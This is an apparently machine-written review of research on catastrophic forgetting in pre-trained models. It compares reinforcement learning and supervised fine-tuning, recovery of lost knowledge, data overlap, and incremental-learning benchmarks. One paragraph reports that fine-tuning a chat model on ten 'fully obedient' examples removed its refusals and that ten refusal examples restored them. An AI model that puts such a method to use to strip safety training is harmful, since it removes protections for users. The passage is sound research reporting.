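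A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model then improved less on the new task than it did at the higher rate, even after ten epochs instead of two. Marek and colleagues similarly found that models trained at low learning rates forget less but need many more steps.

### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to how little it changes the model's answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use and tested it on six general benchmarks. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two. As the new skill improved, general scores stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most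 sharply in mathematics.

They propose that forgetting depends on

E_x[KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model's answers, π₀, and the trained model's answers, π, on questions x from the new task. This would be very useful in practice, because a developer could estimate forgetting without any old data. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

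The image experiment also shows why two equally accurate models can forget different amounts. The network had to classify digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network assigns probability 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "6" and 0.2 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by removing the odd digits and rescaling the rest to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) of 0.22 nats. Supervised training that always labels the picture "6" is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.61 nats.

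Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting network. Their theorem uses KL(π ‖ π₀), while the proposed law uses KL(π₀ ‖ π). The law's divergence is infinite for every perfect solution in the example, because the starting network gave some probability to odd digits. This difference probably matters little in practice, since real networks never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. The theorem's divergence also predicted forgetting almost as well (93%).

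A network trained on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training is therefore not harmful in itself, provided the training answers are close to what the model would already produce.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In one case, a small Llama model trained on general knowledge diverged less when the training used its own earlier answers than when it used the larger model's (39.3 against 48.4), but it forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). Divergence therefore helps predict forgetting but does not fully determine it.

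On-policy training also depends on pre-training, because it can reinforce only answers the model sometimes gives. A model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Even a capable model may forget if the new task is too different from anything it already does. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget as the new behaviour moved further from its starting behaviour.

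### A theory of forgetting in post-training

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model that mixes two kinds of output. Let p_o be the distribution of old outputs and p_n the distribution of new ones. The model is

q_β = β p_o + (1 − β) p_n,

so β is the share of its outputs that follow the old behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone minimises KL(p_n ‖ q_β). If the old and new outputs don't overlap, this equals log[1/(1 − β)], which is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is zero. The best value is therefore β* = 0. The model abandons the old behaviour completely, even though it could represent both perfectly. The same holds when the outputs overlap, as long as the two distributions differ.

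For reinforcement learning, they assume a target that keeps a share α of the old behaviour, p_α = α p_o + (1 − α) p_n. Training minimises KL(q_β ‖ p_α), and the best value is β* = α. They also show that training barely disturbs the old behaviour itself if the two distributions are far apart. For Gaussians with the same spread, the pull on the old mean depends on how often the mixture mistakes an old output for a new one. For the target mixture, this probability is at most

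½ √[(1 − α)/α] × exp(−δ²/8),

where δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If α is 0.5, the limit is 0.30 at a distance of 2 and 0.006 at a distance of 6.

However, the main contrast arises because the target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour, while the target for supervised training does not. If the target for reinforcement learning were p_n alone, the best value of β would also be 0. Conversely, the paper proves that supervised training keeps a share λ of the old behaviour if a share λ of its training data is old.

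Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan justify the target by assuming a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. But Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting without any such penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that the penalty usually made little difference, so the theory does not explain those results. The theory also leaves out the prompt. A real language model can keep its old responses to old prompts while learning new responses to new ones, so producing more of one behaviour need not mean producing less of the other.

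### Whether the lost knowledge can be recovered

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model still stores facts it seems to have forgotten. They taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about another 20,000 invented people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

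They then fine-tuned copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of the new task recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end recovered to 96%. The two halves shared no questions, so the model could not have relearned the test answers during fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence that knowledge survived than Pi0's fast relearning, because Pi0 was retrained and tested on the same tasks.

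Their safety experiment is less conclusive. Training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the score to about 99%. The model may have kept its earlier safety training, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn it from ten examples.

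In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that forgotten knowledge can return even without retraining on old data. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

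To explain this, they represent each person by a vector

k_i = √s μ + √(1 − s) e_i,

where μ is the same for everyone, e_i is specific to the person, and s is the strength of the shared part. Suppose everyone in A comes from a northern city, and everyone in B and the new set from a southern one. Each new person pushes the model's answers towards southern cities. Because all the vectors share μ, the push also moves the internal states of the people in A, by approximately

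dh_A/dt ≈ −s × (average error signal from the new people).

Southern cities then score higher than the right answers for A, although the model still ranks most of the right answers first among northern cities. This shift happens quickly because, with s at 0.5 and 1,000 new people, the shared error has a weight of 0.5 in every state, while each new person's own error has a weight of only 0.001 in that person's state.

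The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which keeps each internal state at a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift starts to hide their answers too, so training reduces it and A's answers reappear. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts build up and cause the lasting decline.

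Palit and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening in trained models. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer trained on invented people. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. But facts returned without intervention in that model only when the answers could not be predicted from the new subjects. In ordinary text, a person's country or language can often be guessed from their name, so spontaneous recovery may be uncommon.

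Vision models show more actual loss of knowledge. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate head for each pair. They used a crosscoder, a second network that describes the transformer's activity after every task with one shared set of features. For each old task, they built a new head that read the important features in their current directions. This should have restored accuracy if the features had only changed direction. It did for the first task but barely helped with the others, so they concluded that most of the loss came from features fading. However, the crosscoder only approximates the transformer's features, and a head trained on the old images might have recovered more accuracy.

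Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, trained ResNets on 50 tasks in turn and fitted a new linear classifier for the first task at each layer, before and after training on the other 49. Accuracy fell more, and sooner, in later layers. At the last layer, it stopped falling after about ten further tasks, and the network still held some information about the first task. Some of the remaining accuracy may not reflect memory, because a linear classifier can often separate classes fairly well even on random features.

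They also give a theory of this levelling off, but it adds little. It measures the loss at a layer by

D = min_T max_x ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖,

where h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the layer's features for an image before and after later training, and T is the linear transformation that best aligns them. Setting T to zero shows that D can never exceed the length of the longest old feature vector. The paper's long-run limit is that same length multiplied by two constants, neither of which can be below 1, so it is never tighter than this simple limit.

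Some loss is also unavoidable when a model has little capacity left. In a test by Marek and colleagues, such a model, trained on English and Spanish, could improve its Spanish only by losing earlier knowledge.

### Replies from those who consider pre-trained models robust

Most of these experiments did not compare pre-trained networks with randomly initialized ones. Without that comparison, the studies of large language models show that pre-training does not prevent forgetting, but not whether it reduces it. Boschini and colleagues did make the comparison, and their pre-trained network drifted less than the randomly initialized one. Their ResNet-18 was also small and had far less pre-training than the transformers that forgot least in the tests by Ramasesh and colleagues.

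The recovery experiments support the defenders' view that a model keeps its knowledge, but not that it keeps its performance. A deployed model needs to give the right answers, and restoring them usually takes old data or a targeted correction. The best remedy Zheng and colleagues found without old data was to freeze the model's lower layers, which raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to only 44%, although the model still had almost all of the knowledge.

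The defenders' best answer is that the damage comes largely from supervised training on unfamiliar answers. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train large pre-trained robot models on a sequence of tasks and found little forgetting, even without special measures to prevent it. The large pre-trained model was one of several contributing factors, and removing any one of them brought catastrophic forgetting back.

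## Whether the gain comes from overlap between pre-training data and the tasks

Many of the benchmarks used to support these views contain classes that also occur in the pre-training data. For example, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet both include tigers and lawn mowers. If a model pre-trained on ImageNet still recognises tigers after ten tasks, it may have retained what it learned in the first task, or it may be relying on what it learned about tigers during pre-training. In the second case, pre-training would be much less useful for classes that appear in no large public dataset.

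Overlap could also make the sequence easier to learn by helping with task identification. A backbone pre-trained on both tigers and lawn mowers already has features for telling them apart, even if the two classes later arrive in different tasks.

### Removing similar classes from ImageNet

The usual control is to pre-train on only 611 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out the 389 that are similar or identical to classes in the later tasks. When Wang and colleagues applied this control to CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks, final average accuracy was 88.05% for HiDe-Prompt, 69.00% for S-Prompt++ (S-Prompt with a single head for all classes) and 65.07% for CODA-Prompt.

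HiDe-Prompt had scored 92.61% with supervised pre-training on all of ImageNet21k, so its error rate rose from 7.4% to 12.0%, but it kept most of its accuracy. S-Prompt++ seems to have lost much more, since a similar plain design with task-specific prompts scored 85.11% with full pre-training.

This test changed the amount of pre-training data as well as the overlap, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. The 611 classes have roughly 0.8 million images, a small fraction of the number in ImageNet21k. The backbone may also have been smaller, since others who used this control pre-trained a network with about a quarter of the parameters of the one in Wang and colleagues' main tests.

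The method of pre-training can matter as much as the data. The plain design lost 12 points from the switch to self-supervised pre-training alone, when the pre-training data still contained every overlapping class, so the low score of S-Prompt++ may not come from the loss of overlap. HiDe-Prompt was not sensitive to that switch, so its drop of 4.6 points is probably a better estimate of the effect of losing overlap.

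Lin and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they used the same small transformer, DeiT-S, pre-trained with and without the 389 classes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for their method, TPL, and for joint training on all the tasks at once.

| Sequence | Joint, classes removed | TPL, classes removed | Joint, full ImageNet | TPL, full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | 95.8 | 92.3 | 96.9 | 94.9 |
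| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 82.8 | 76.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, five tasks | 72.5 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ten tasks | 72.5 | 67.2 | 85.7 | 83.9 |
| Average, including CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks | 81.3 | 76.2 | 87.1 | 85.2 |

Without any pre-training, TPL averaged 57.5% on the same five sequences. Full pre-training therefore added 27.7 points, and 18.7 of those, or about two thirds, remained after the similar classes were removed from the pre-training data. The other third is a rough upper limit on what overlap contributed, because the removal also cut the pre-training data by about 39%, which may have caused some of the drop. The run without pre-training had no frozen transformer to build on, so it had to learn all its features from the tasks.

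Overlap had very different effects on the two larger datasets. With Tiny ImageNet, full pre-training covers the classes that the model later learns. Restoring those classes to the pre-training data raised accuracy by 13 points for joint training and by 15 to 17 for TPL, so most of the gain there has little to do with continual learning. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, joint training improved by less than a point but TPL improved by 5.9, which shrank the gap between them from 6.2 points to 1.2.

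A plausible explanation for the CIFAR-100 result is that joint training already compares every class with every other, so pre-training on those classes together adds little. Sequential training lacks those comparisons and therefore benefits more. If this is right, overlap can make a continual learning method look better even when it barely changes the joint training result. But the 389 classes may also have helped just by making the pre-training data more varied.

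These final accuracies depend on both how well the model learned each task and how much it later forgot. Mehta and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are better evidence on forgetting. Pre-training cut forgetting by about two thirds, even when similar classes were removed from the pre-training data. Overlap therefore can't explain the whole reduction, at least when the model is told which task each test example belongs to.

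### The starting model and the algorithm

Another way to limit overlap is to choose later tasks that the pre-training data do not cover. *An Analysis of Initial Training Strategies for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Petit, Soumm et al., 2023) did this for five of its 16 datasets, which included amphibians, fungi and plants absent from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The other 11 included traffic signs, logos, faces, paintings and drawings.

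The experiments compared 13 ways of preparing the starting model. Some models were trained only on the first group of classes in the sequence, some only on external data, and some on both. Each was combined with three algorithms that store no images from earlier steps. BSIL updates the network at every step, while DSLDA and FeTrIL freeze it and update only the classifier. The experiments also used two ways of dividing the classes into steps, and totalled 1,248 runs.

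A regression estimated how much of the variation between runs was due to each choice:

| Outcome | Starting model | Algorithm | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 32% | 11% | 24% |
| Average accuracy, adjusted for accuracy on the first classes | 10% | 22% | 6% |
| Forgetting | 6% | 61% | 3% |

These figures are probably shares of the total variation, although Petit and colleagues call them partial η², which would compare each factor only with the unexplained variation. The first row adds up to 67% and the last to 70%, almost the same as the 69% and 71% of variation that the two regressions explain.

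The starting model mattered about three times as much as the algorithm for accuracy, but only a tenth as much for forgetting. This fits the suspicion that pre-training mostly raises the level from which accuracy falls. Higher accuracy on the first classes even went with slightly more forgetting, about 1.6 points for every ten points of initial accuracy. (The paper's text describes this as 16 points of forgetting for one point of accuracy, which is right only if "one point" means the whole range from 0 to 100%.)

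However, such shares depend on which options the researchers include. Two of the three algorithms freeze the backbone, and with those, the choice of starting model had no clear effect on forgetting. With BSIL, which updates the weights, most of the pre-trained networks that had also adapted to the first classes forgot less than networks trained on the first classes alone. Pre-training can therefore affect forgetting when the weights can change, and averaging over all three algorithms partly hides this.

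The best starting model overall was a frozen transformer pre-trained with DINOv2, a self-supervised method, on about 150 million images. It gave the highest accuracy in 19 of the 32 combinations of dataset and class division, and it forgot less than the other models despite its high initial accuracy. But its pre-training images came largely from ImageNet21k, as did three of the five datasets chosen to avoid overlap. Those three datasets are therefore not a fair control for this model, though they are for networks pre-trained on standard ImageNet.

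The ResNet-50 results are a cleaner test because that model's external data came only from standard ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy (%) over all 16 datasets, most of which have few direct counterparts among the standard ImageNet classes.

| Algorithm | Trained on the first classes only | Pre-trained, then adapted to the first classes |
|---|---|---|
| BSIL | 44.9 | 62.9 |
| DSLDA | 53.7 | 65.3 |
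| FeTrIL | 51.0 | 68.4 |

The gain of 12 to 18 points is good evidence that pre-training helps accuracy without much overlap in classes.

### Unequal gains across algorithms

Lee, Zhong and Wang found in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) that the gain from pre-training depended heavily on the algorithm. Their study covered seven starting models, 11 algorithms and five datasets, each split into 20 class-incremental tasks. In most runs, the model saw each image once, and the replay methods could store 1,000 images in total.

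Starting from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet instead of random weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.7 points for A-GEM, which uses stored examples to constrain each update. The gain was 4.4 points for a version of elastic weight consolidation, 34.6 for ordinary replay and 42.4 for iCaRL. Pre-training also reversed the order of iCaRL and SCR, another replay method. Without it, SCR reached 25.8% and iCaRL 14.3%, while with it SCR reached 51.9% and iCaRL 56.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods benefit more from pre-training when they constrain training less.

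Gains also varied between methods in Lin and colleagues' tests, where the overlapping classes were absent. Pre-training raised average accuracy by 15 to 38 points for 13 of the 15 methods, left one unchanged, and lowered A-GEM's from 45.8% to 31.2%. Differences in overlap therefore can't be the main reason some methods gain more than others.

Lee and colleagues deliberately included a dataset with extreme overlap, 100 classes taken from ImageNet itself. With ordinary replay, pre-training added 48.4 points on this set, 34.6 on CIFAR-100 and 19.8 on bird species, the order one would expect if overlap drives the gain. With SCR, however, pre-training added the most on the birds (37.4 points, against 34.1 on the ImageNet classes), so overlap alone doesn't predict the size of the gain.

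Forgetting scores can make pre-training look worse than it is, because a network that has learned almost nothing has little to forget. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, seven of nine algorithms forgot more with the pre-trained ResNet-18 than with random weights. With elastic weight consolidation, forgetting rose from 2 points to 89, but the network without pre-training had a final accuracy of 1%, which is no better than guessing.

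The results with ordinary replay are more informative. Both networks lost about 50 points of accuracy, but final accuracy was 9% without pre-training and 44% with it. Adding the lost points back gives a rough estimate of what each network had learned. By that estimate, the pre-trained network kept nearly half of it and the other about a seventh. Whether pre-training reduced forgetting here therefore depends on whether forgetting is measured by points lost or by the share retained. Ramasesh and colleagues' accuracy-matched comparison avoids this ambiguity.

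The networks also differed in more than their starting weights. The network without pre-training had fewer channels, received smaller images on most datasets, and used a learning rate ten times higher. CLIP forgot less than the other pre-trained networks with most algorithms, but its learning rate was 0.000001, compared with 0.01 for the others. Such small steps could reduce forgetting whatever the pre-training data contained.

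### Tasks far from the pre-training data

If the gain came only from overlap, pre-training would not help with unfamiliar kinds of image. Petit and colleagues found that it helped less on data far from ImageNet, such as drawings and faces. On a set of 1,000 faces, training a ResNet-50 on the first classes alone worked better than the leading pre-trained models. However, these datasets also have smaller images, so either the subject or the resolution could explain the smaller benefit.

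In *A Reality Check on Pre-training for Exemplar-free Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot, three of the same researchers, returned to the question with larger datasets of 1,000 classes each, covering faces, dried plants, living species and landmarks. They conclude that pre-trained models are preferable when their pre-training data cover the domain well, but that training on the first classes remains useful when the domain is very different. They also found that supervised convolutional networks remain competitive, which counts against always choosing a large self-supervised transformer.

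The pre-trained models did well on living species, which are common in ImageNet21k, and badly on faces, which none of the pre-training datasets specifically covered. Overlap alone explains the landmark results less well. About 10% of the images used to pre-train DINOv2 resemble landmarks, and they include the collection the test classes came from. Even so, Feillet and colleagues got higher accuracy from networks trained only on the first landmark classes and some added classes, with about a thousandth as many images.

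Including the test domain in the pre-training data was therefore not enough to give the best result. The smaller networks had the advantage of training with landmark labels, whereas DINOv2 learned without labels from a collection that mostly covered other subjects. All the algorithms in this study kept the backbone frozen, so the comparison measures how useful the features are, not how well the weights resist forgetting.

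Some studies test overlap more directly by adding it to the pre-training data. Jodelet (2024) trained a feature extractor on synthetic images of the classes that would arrive later. On CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, this worked better than training on real images of other classes, which is good evidence that matching classes help. Feillet and colleagues instead generated new classes from the same general domain as the tasks, and found that these were not necessarily more useful than well-chosen ImageNet classes. Matching the subject matter may therefore help less than matching the classes themselves.

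Pre-trained features can also work well on images that look little like photographs. Wang and colleagues tested HiDe-Prompt on the five image datasets that Mehta and colleagues had used, most of which contain digits, letters or clothing. Accuracy was 93.8% with supervised pre-training and 94.9% with self-supervised pre-training. But such different datasets are easy to tell apart, which makes it easier to identify the task. The method also mattered, since CODA-Prompt scored only 64.2% and 51.7% on the same sequence.

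Newly collected images can still overlap with the pre-training data. ImageNet-R, for example, consists of new renditions of ImageNet classes. A good score on it shows that a model can handle new styles, but is weak evidence that it can handle new classes.

### An experiment that would separate overlap from general features

None of these experiments varies overlap while holding everything else fixed. A better test would compare the network pre-trained on the 611 classes left after removing the 389 similar ones with a second network pre-trained on all 389 similar classes and 222 of the others. If both networks had the same architecture, number of images and training method, the amount of data could not explain a difference between them. A third network of the same size, starting from random weights, would show how much pre-training helps in total.

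A stronger version would split the CIFAR-100 classes that have close counterparts in ImageNet into two halves. One network would be pre-trained on the counterparts of the first half and another on those of the second, and both networks would also be pre-trained on the same unrelated classes. Each CIFAR-100 class could then be compared across a network pre-trained on its counterpart and one that was not, so differences in difficulty between classes would cancel out.

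Both networks should then learn the same sequence of tasks with all their weights trainable, since freezing the backbone would make it impossible to test whether pre-trained weights resist change. The researchers would stop training each network on a task once it reached a set accuracy, the same for both, and measure how far accuracy on each class later fell. They would also need to run the test both with and without giving the networks the task's identity, because overlap may mainly help them identify the task.

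If accuracy on a class fell much less only in the network whose pre-training data included a matching class, overlap would explain most of the gain. If both pre-trained networks forgot the class about equally, and much less than the network that started from random weights, the gain would come from general features. Repeating the test on medical scans or satellite images would then show how much those features help with other kinds of images.

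## Whether the gain holds in all three settings

A training method can work almost perfectly in one setting and fail completely in another, so a benefit from pre-training in one setting may not carry over to the others. Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same methods in all three settings, using the five pairs of digits and CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. Replay stored 100 images per class.

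| Training | Digits: task | Digits: domain | Digits: class | CIFAR-100: task | CIFAR-100: domain | CIFAR-100: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

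The digit networks had no pre-training. In class-incremental learning, unprotected training scored 19.9%, which is what a network would score if it labelled the last pair of digits correctly and all the others wrongly. Elastic weight consolidation closed 96% of the gap between unprotected and joint training in task-incremental learning, but only 8% in domain-incremental learning and 1% in class-incremental learning. Replay closed at least 87% of the gap in all three settings.

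The CIFAR-100 networks had some pre-training. Their five convolutional layers were trained on CIFAR-10, then frozen while the layers above them learned the new tasks. Without a method to prevent forgetting, the networks still forgot earlier classes severely in class-incremental learning. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so this is weak evidence about large pre-trained models, but it shows that freezing the lower layers doesn't protect the trainable layers above them.

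The domain-incremental version of CIFAR-100 is also rather artificial. The researchers divided the classes among the tasks at random, so each of the ten labels covers ten unrelated classes. Even joint training scored lower on predicting these labels than on naming the class. More recent benchmarks use the same objects in different styles or surroundings, which is closer to what a deployed system would face.

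### Task-incremental learning

The benefit of pre-training is clearest in this setting. Mehta and colleagues found that, compared with starting from random weights, it removed about two thirds of the forgetting on tasks from one dataset, but much less on very different tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues' large transformer lost under 2 points per task.

Separate heads make these low figures easier to reach. Later training leaves an old task's head unchanged, and the model chooses only among that task's classes. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, tested a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet21k in all three settings. Without any tuning, its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 94.8% when it chose among only the ten classes in the image's task and 81.3% when it chose among all hundred. The backbone was the same in both tests, so drift in its features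 can't explain the 13.5-point gap.

The remaining errors in this setting often come from a failure to learn. Luo and colleagues' method learns a small correction to the backbone's features on the first task, then freezes everything except the classifier. The correction raised final accuracy on types of aircraft from 66.2% to 74.9%, but accuracy on flowers was 99.9% with or without it. Since the features stay fixed after the first task, the remaining errors on aircraft probably reflect details the features don't capture.

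Low forgetting is also fairly easy to achieve here. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by van de Ven and colleagues, splitting the trainable parameters into a small separate network for each task gave 76.8% accuracy, slightly more than replay or elastic weight consolidation. A frozen pre-trained backbone with one head per task also forgets nothing, so weights that resist forgetting are useful here only if continuing to train them improves accuracy.

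### Domain-incremental learning

Much more forgetting can remain when the domains change. Oh, Kong and Shin (2026), in *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, trained 13 methods on the same frozen transformer. One of their benchmarks was DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick doodles. CODA-Prompt, which trains one pool of prompts and one head on every domain, had an average accuracy across domains of 71.3% just after learning each one, but 50.6% at the end of training. Its accuracy on doodles fell from 68.4% to 21.2%.

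Other experiments show a similar loss. CODA-Prompt's forgetting measure on DomainNet was 21.5 points in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (Kong, Oh and Shin, 2026) and 26.0 in *Versatile Incremental Learning* (Park, Lee and Park). When Park and colleagues instead split DomainNet by class into five tasks, the measure was 15.0. So a change of domain can cause more forgetting than new classes do, the opposite of the result for digits.

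Keeping separate parameters for each domain prevents most of the loss, provided the system can tell the domains apart. SOYO, a 2025 method that does this, averaged 71.0% on DomainNet just after learning each domain and 69.9% at the end. Oh and colleagues' method, Lamarck, trains prompts, adapters and a head for each domain, starting from those of the previous one. For each test image, it compares the frozen backbone's ordinary features with each domain's average features, after correcting for their spread, and uses the parameters of the nearest domain. This selection step needs no training and extends the use of stored centroids in *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022).

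The table gives final accuracy in per cent. OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four styles. In CDDB-Hard, the task is to classify images as real or fake, and the fakes come from five sources.

| Method | DomainNet | OfficeHome | CDDB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt, shared prompts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 72.9 |
| SOYO, separate parameters | 69.9 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| Lamarck, separate parameters | 69.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
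| Lamarck, using the last domain's parameters for every image | 48.4 | 85.6 | 77.1 |
| One linear head trained on all domains together | 64.1 | 87.0 | 80.6 |

In the two rows for Lamarck, identifying the domain adds 21 points on DomainNet and 16 on CDDB-Hard, but only 3 on OfficeHome. The benefit depends on how much the domains' predictors disagree. On OfficeHome, a single linear head on the frozen features does nearly as well as Lamarck, so there is little to gain from identifying the domain.

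Identification also doesn't need to be very accurate. Lamarck chose the wrong domain for 11.9% of DomainNet images but still classified 60.1% of those misidentified images correctly. The right domain's parameters would have classified 76.9% of them correctly, so the mistakes lowered overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points (0.119 × 16.8). Many of the mistakes involved photographs, often because Lamarck mistook a painting for one. It almost never misidentified doodles, where mistakes would have reduced accuracy more, because no other domain's parameters classified more than 17% of doodles correctly. Pre-training therefore helps by supplying features that separate the domains where a mistake would reduce accuracy most.

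A shared predictor can also retain old domains if training limits how much its outputs for them change. Kong and colleagues freeze the backbone and train a small shared encoder on top of it. For every class in every domain, they store two average feature vectors, one weighted towards the parts of the image the backbone attends to most and the other towards the rest, such as the background. While the encoder learns a new domain, they pass the stored background averages through it and penalise any movement of the results away from fixed reference points, most heavily for the classes and domains that have moved furthest. On DomainNet, removing this penalty raised forgetting from 4.1 to 14.5 points and lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%.

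DUCT, introduced in *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning* (2024), instead trains the backbone on each domain and merges the result into a single shared model. In Kong and colleagues' tests, it had the highest accuracy on DomainNet (66.4%). Its forgetting was 4.1 points on DomainNet but 39.0 points on CDDB-Hard.

These results don't clearly show whether shared or separate parameters are better on DomainNet. SOYO, which uses separate parameters, scored 51.2% in Kong and colleagues' tests, well below DUCT, but 69.9% in Oh and colleagues' tests, where DUCT scored 60.0%. The same three researchers wrote both papers in the same month, so the ranking evidently depends on details of the set-up.

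Results on CORe50, which shows household objects filmed in different surroundings, need even more careful reading. CODA-Prompt scored 99.1% on it in one paper and 84.4% in another. *Memory-Integrated Reconfigurable Adapters* (2025) describes the usual protocol as training on eight of the 11 recording sessions and testing on the other three. Park and colleagues followed it, while Kong and colleagues trained on all 11 sessions and tested on other images from the same sessions. The usual protocol also makes the forgetting measure misleading, because the test contains no images from the domains the model has learned. In Park and colleagues' experiment, plain fine-tuning had a measured forgetting of only 3.1 points, but its final accuracy was 23.5%.

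None of these domain-incremental experiments included a network with random starting weights, so they show how much forgetting remains after pre-training but not how much pre-training removed. Ramasesh and colleagues found little forgetting in their domain-incremental test, but their domains were different species photographed in much the same way, a much smaller change than from photographs to doodles.

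### Class-incremental learning

Fine-tuning a pre-trained backbone on new classes without protecting the old ones usually gives low final accuracy. *SLCA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2023) started from a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet21k and trained it on ten tasks in turn. Final accuracy was 41.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.2% for joint training, and 40.0% on bird species, compared with 88.0%. Janson et al. and Zhou et al. got even lower scores with this baseline.

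The loss has two main sources. The backbone adapts too closely to each new task, so its features become less useful for the others. The head also becomes biased towards new classes, because training on them includes no examples of old ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Replay for Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Models*, describe how the head's weights and scores become larger for new classes than for old ones. An image from an old class can then be labelled as a new class even if its features are intact.

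SLCA (Slow Learner with Classifier Alignment) treats the two problems separately. Zhang and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.005 for the whole network. They cut it 50-fold to 0.0001 for the backbone and doubled it to 0.01 for the head. Like HiDe-Prompt, SLCA retrains the head on artificial features, drawing 256 per class from a Gaussian with that class's stored mean and covariance.

Long retraining can make the head overconfident, so they divide the scores by their overall size before calculating the loss:

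loss = −log [exp(l_y / τ‖l‖) / Σ_c exp(l_c / τ‖l‖)].

Here l is the list of scores for all the classes, l_y is the score for the correct class, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Doubling every score leaves the loss unchanged, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the scores relative to each other.

The table gives their final accuracies in per cent. "Realigned" means that they retrained the head in this way.

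| Backbone | Head | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | Sequential | 41.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| Frozen | Sequential | 63.8 | 34.6 | 60.4 | 24.5 |
| Frozen | Realigned | 75.6 | 51.8 | 83.7 | 53.4 |
| Low learning rate | Sequential | 88.9 | 71.8 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Low learning rate | Realigned | 91.5 | 77.0 | 84.7 | 67.7 |
| Joint training | Joint | 93.2 | 79.6 | 88.0 | 80.3 |

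The two frozen rows isolate the bias in the head, because the features cannot drift. Realigning the head raised accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-100, 17 on ImageNet-R, 23 on birds and 29 on cars. Head bias matters most when the classes are hard to tell apart, which makes sense because a small error in the scores can then change the answer.

The effect of drift is harder to isolate. Accuracy rose by 47 points on CIFAR-100 and 28 on birds with a lower backbone learning rate, but the head's learning rate also changed. The table also has no result for a fast-learning backbone with a realigned head. That result would show how much damage to the features a better head could not repair.

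Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fills part of this gap. After each task, they froze the slowly trained backbone and trained a new linear head on the full data for all the classes. Accuracy tended to rise as the backbone learned more tasks, and by the end it nearly matched that of joint training. So at the low learning rate the backbone was still accumulating useful features, and most of the remaining error came from the head.

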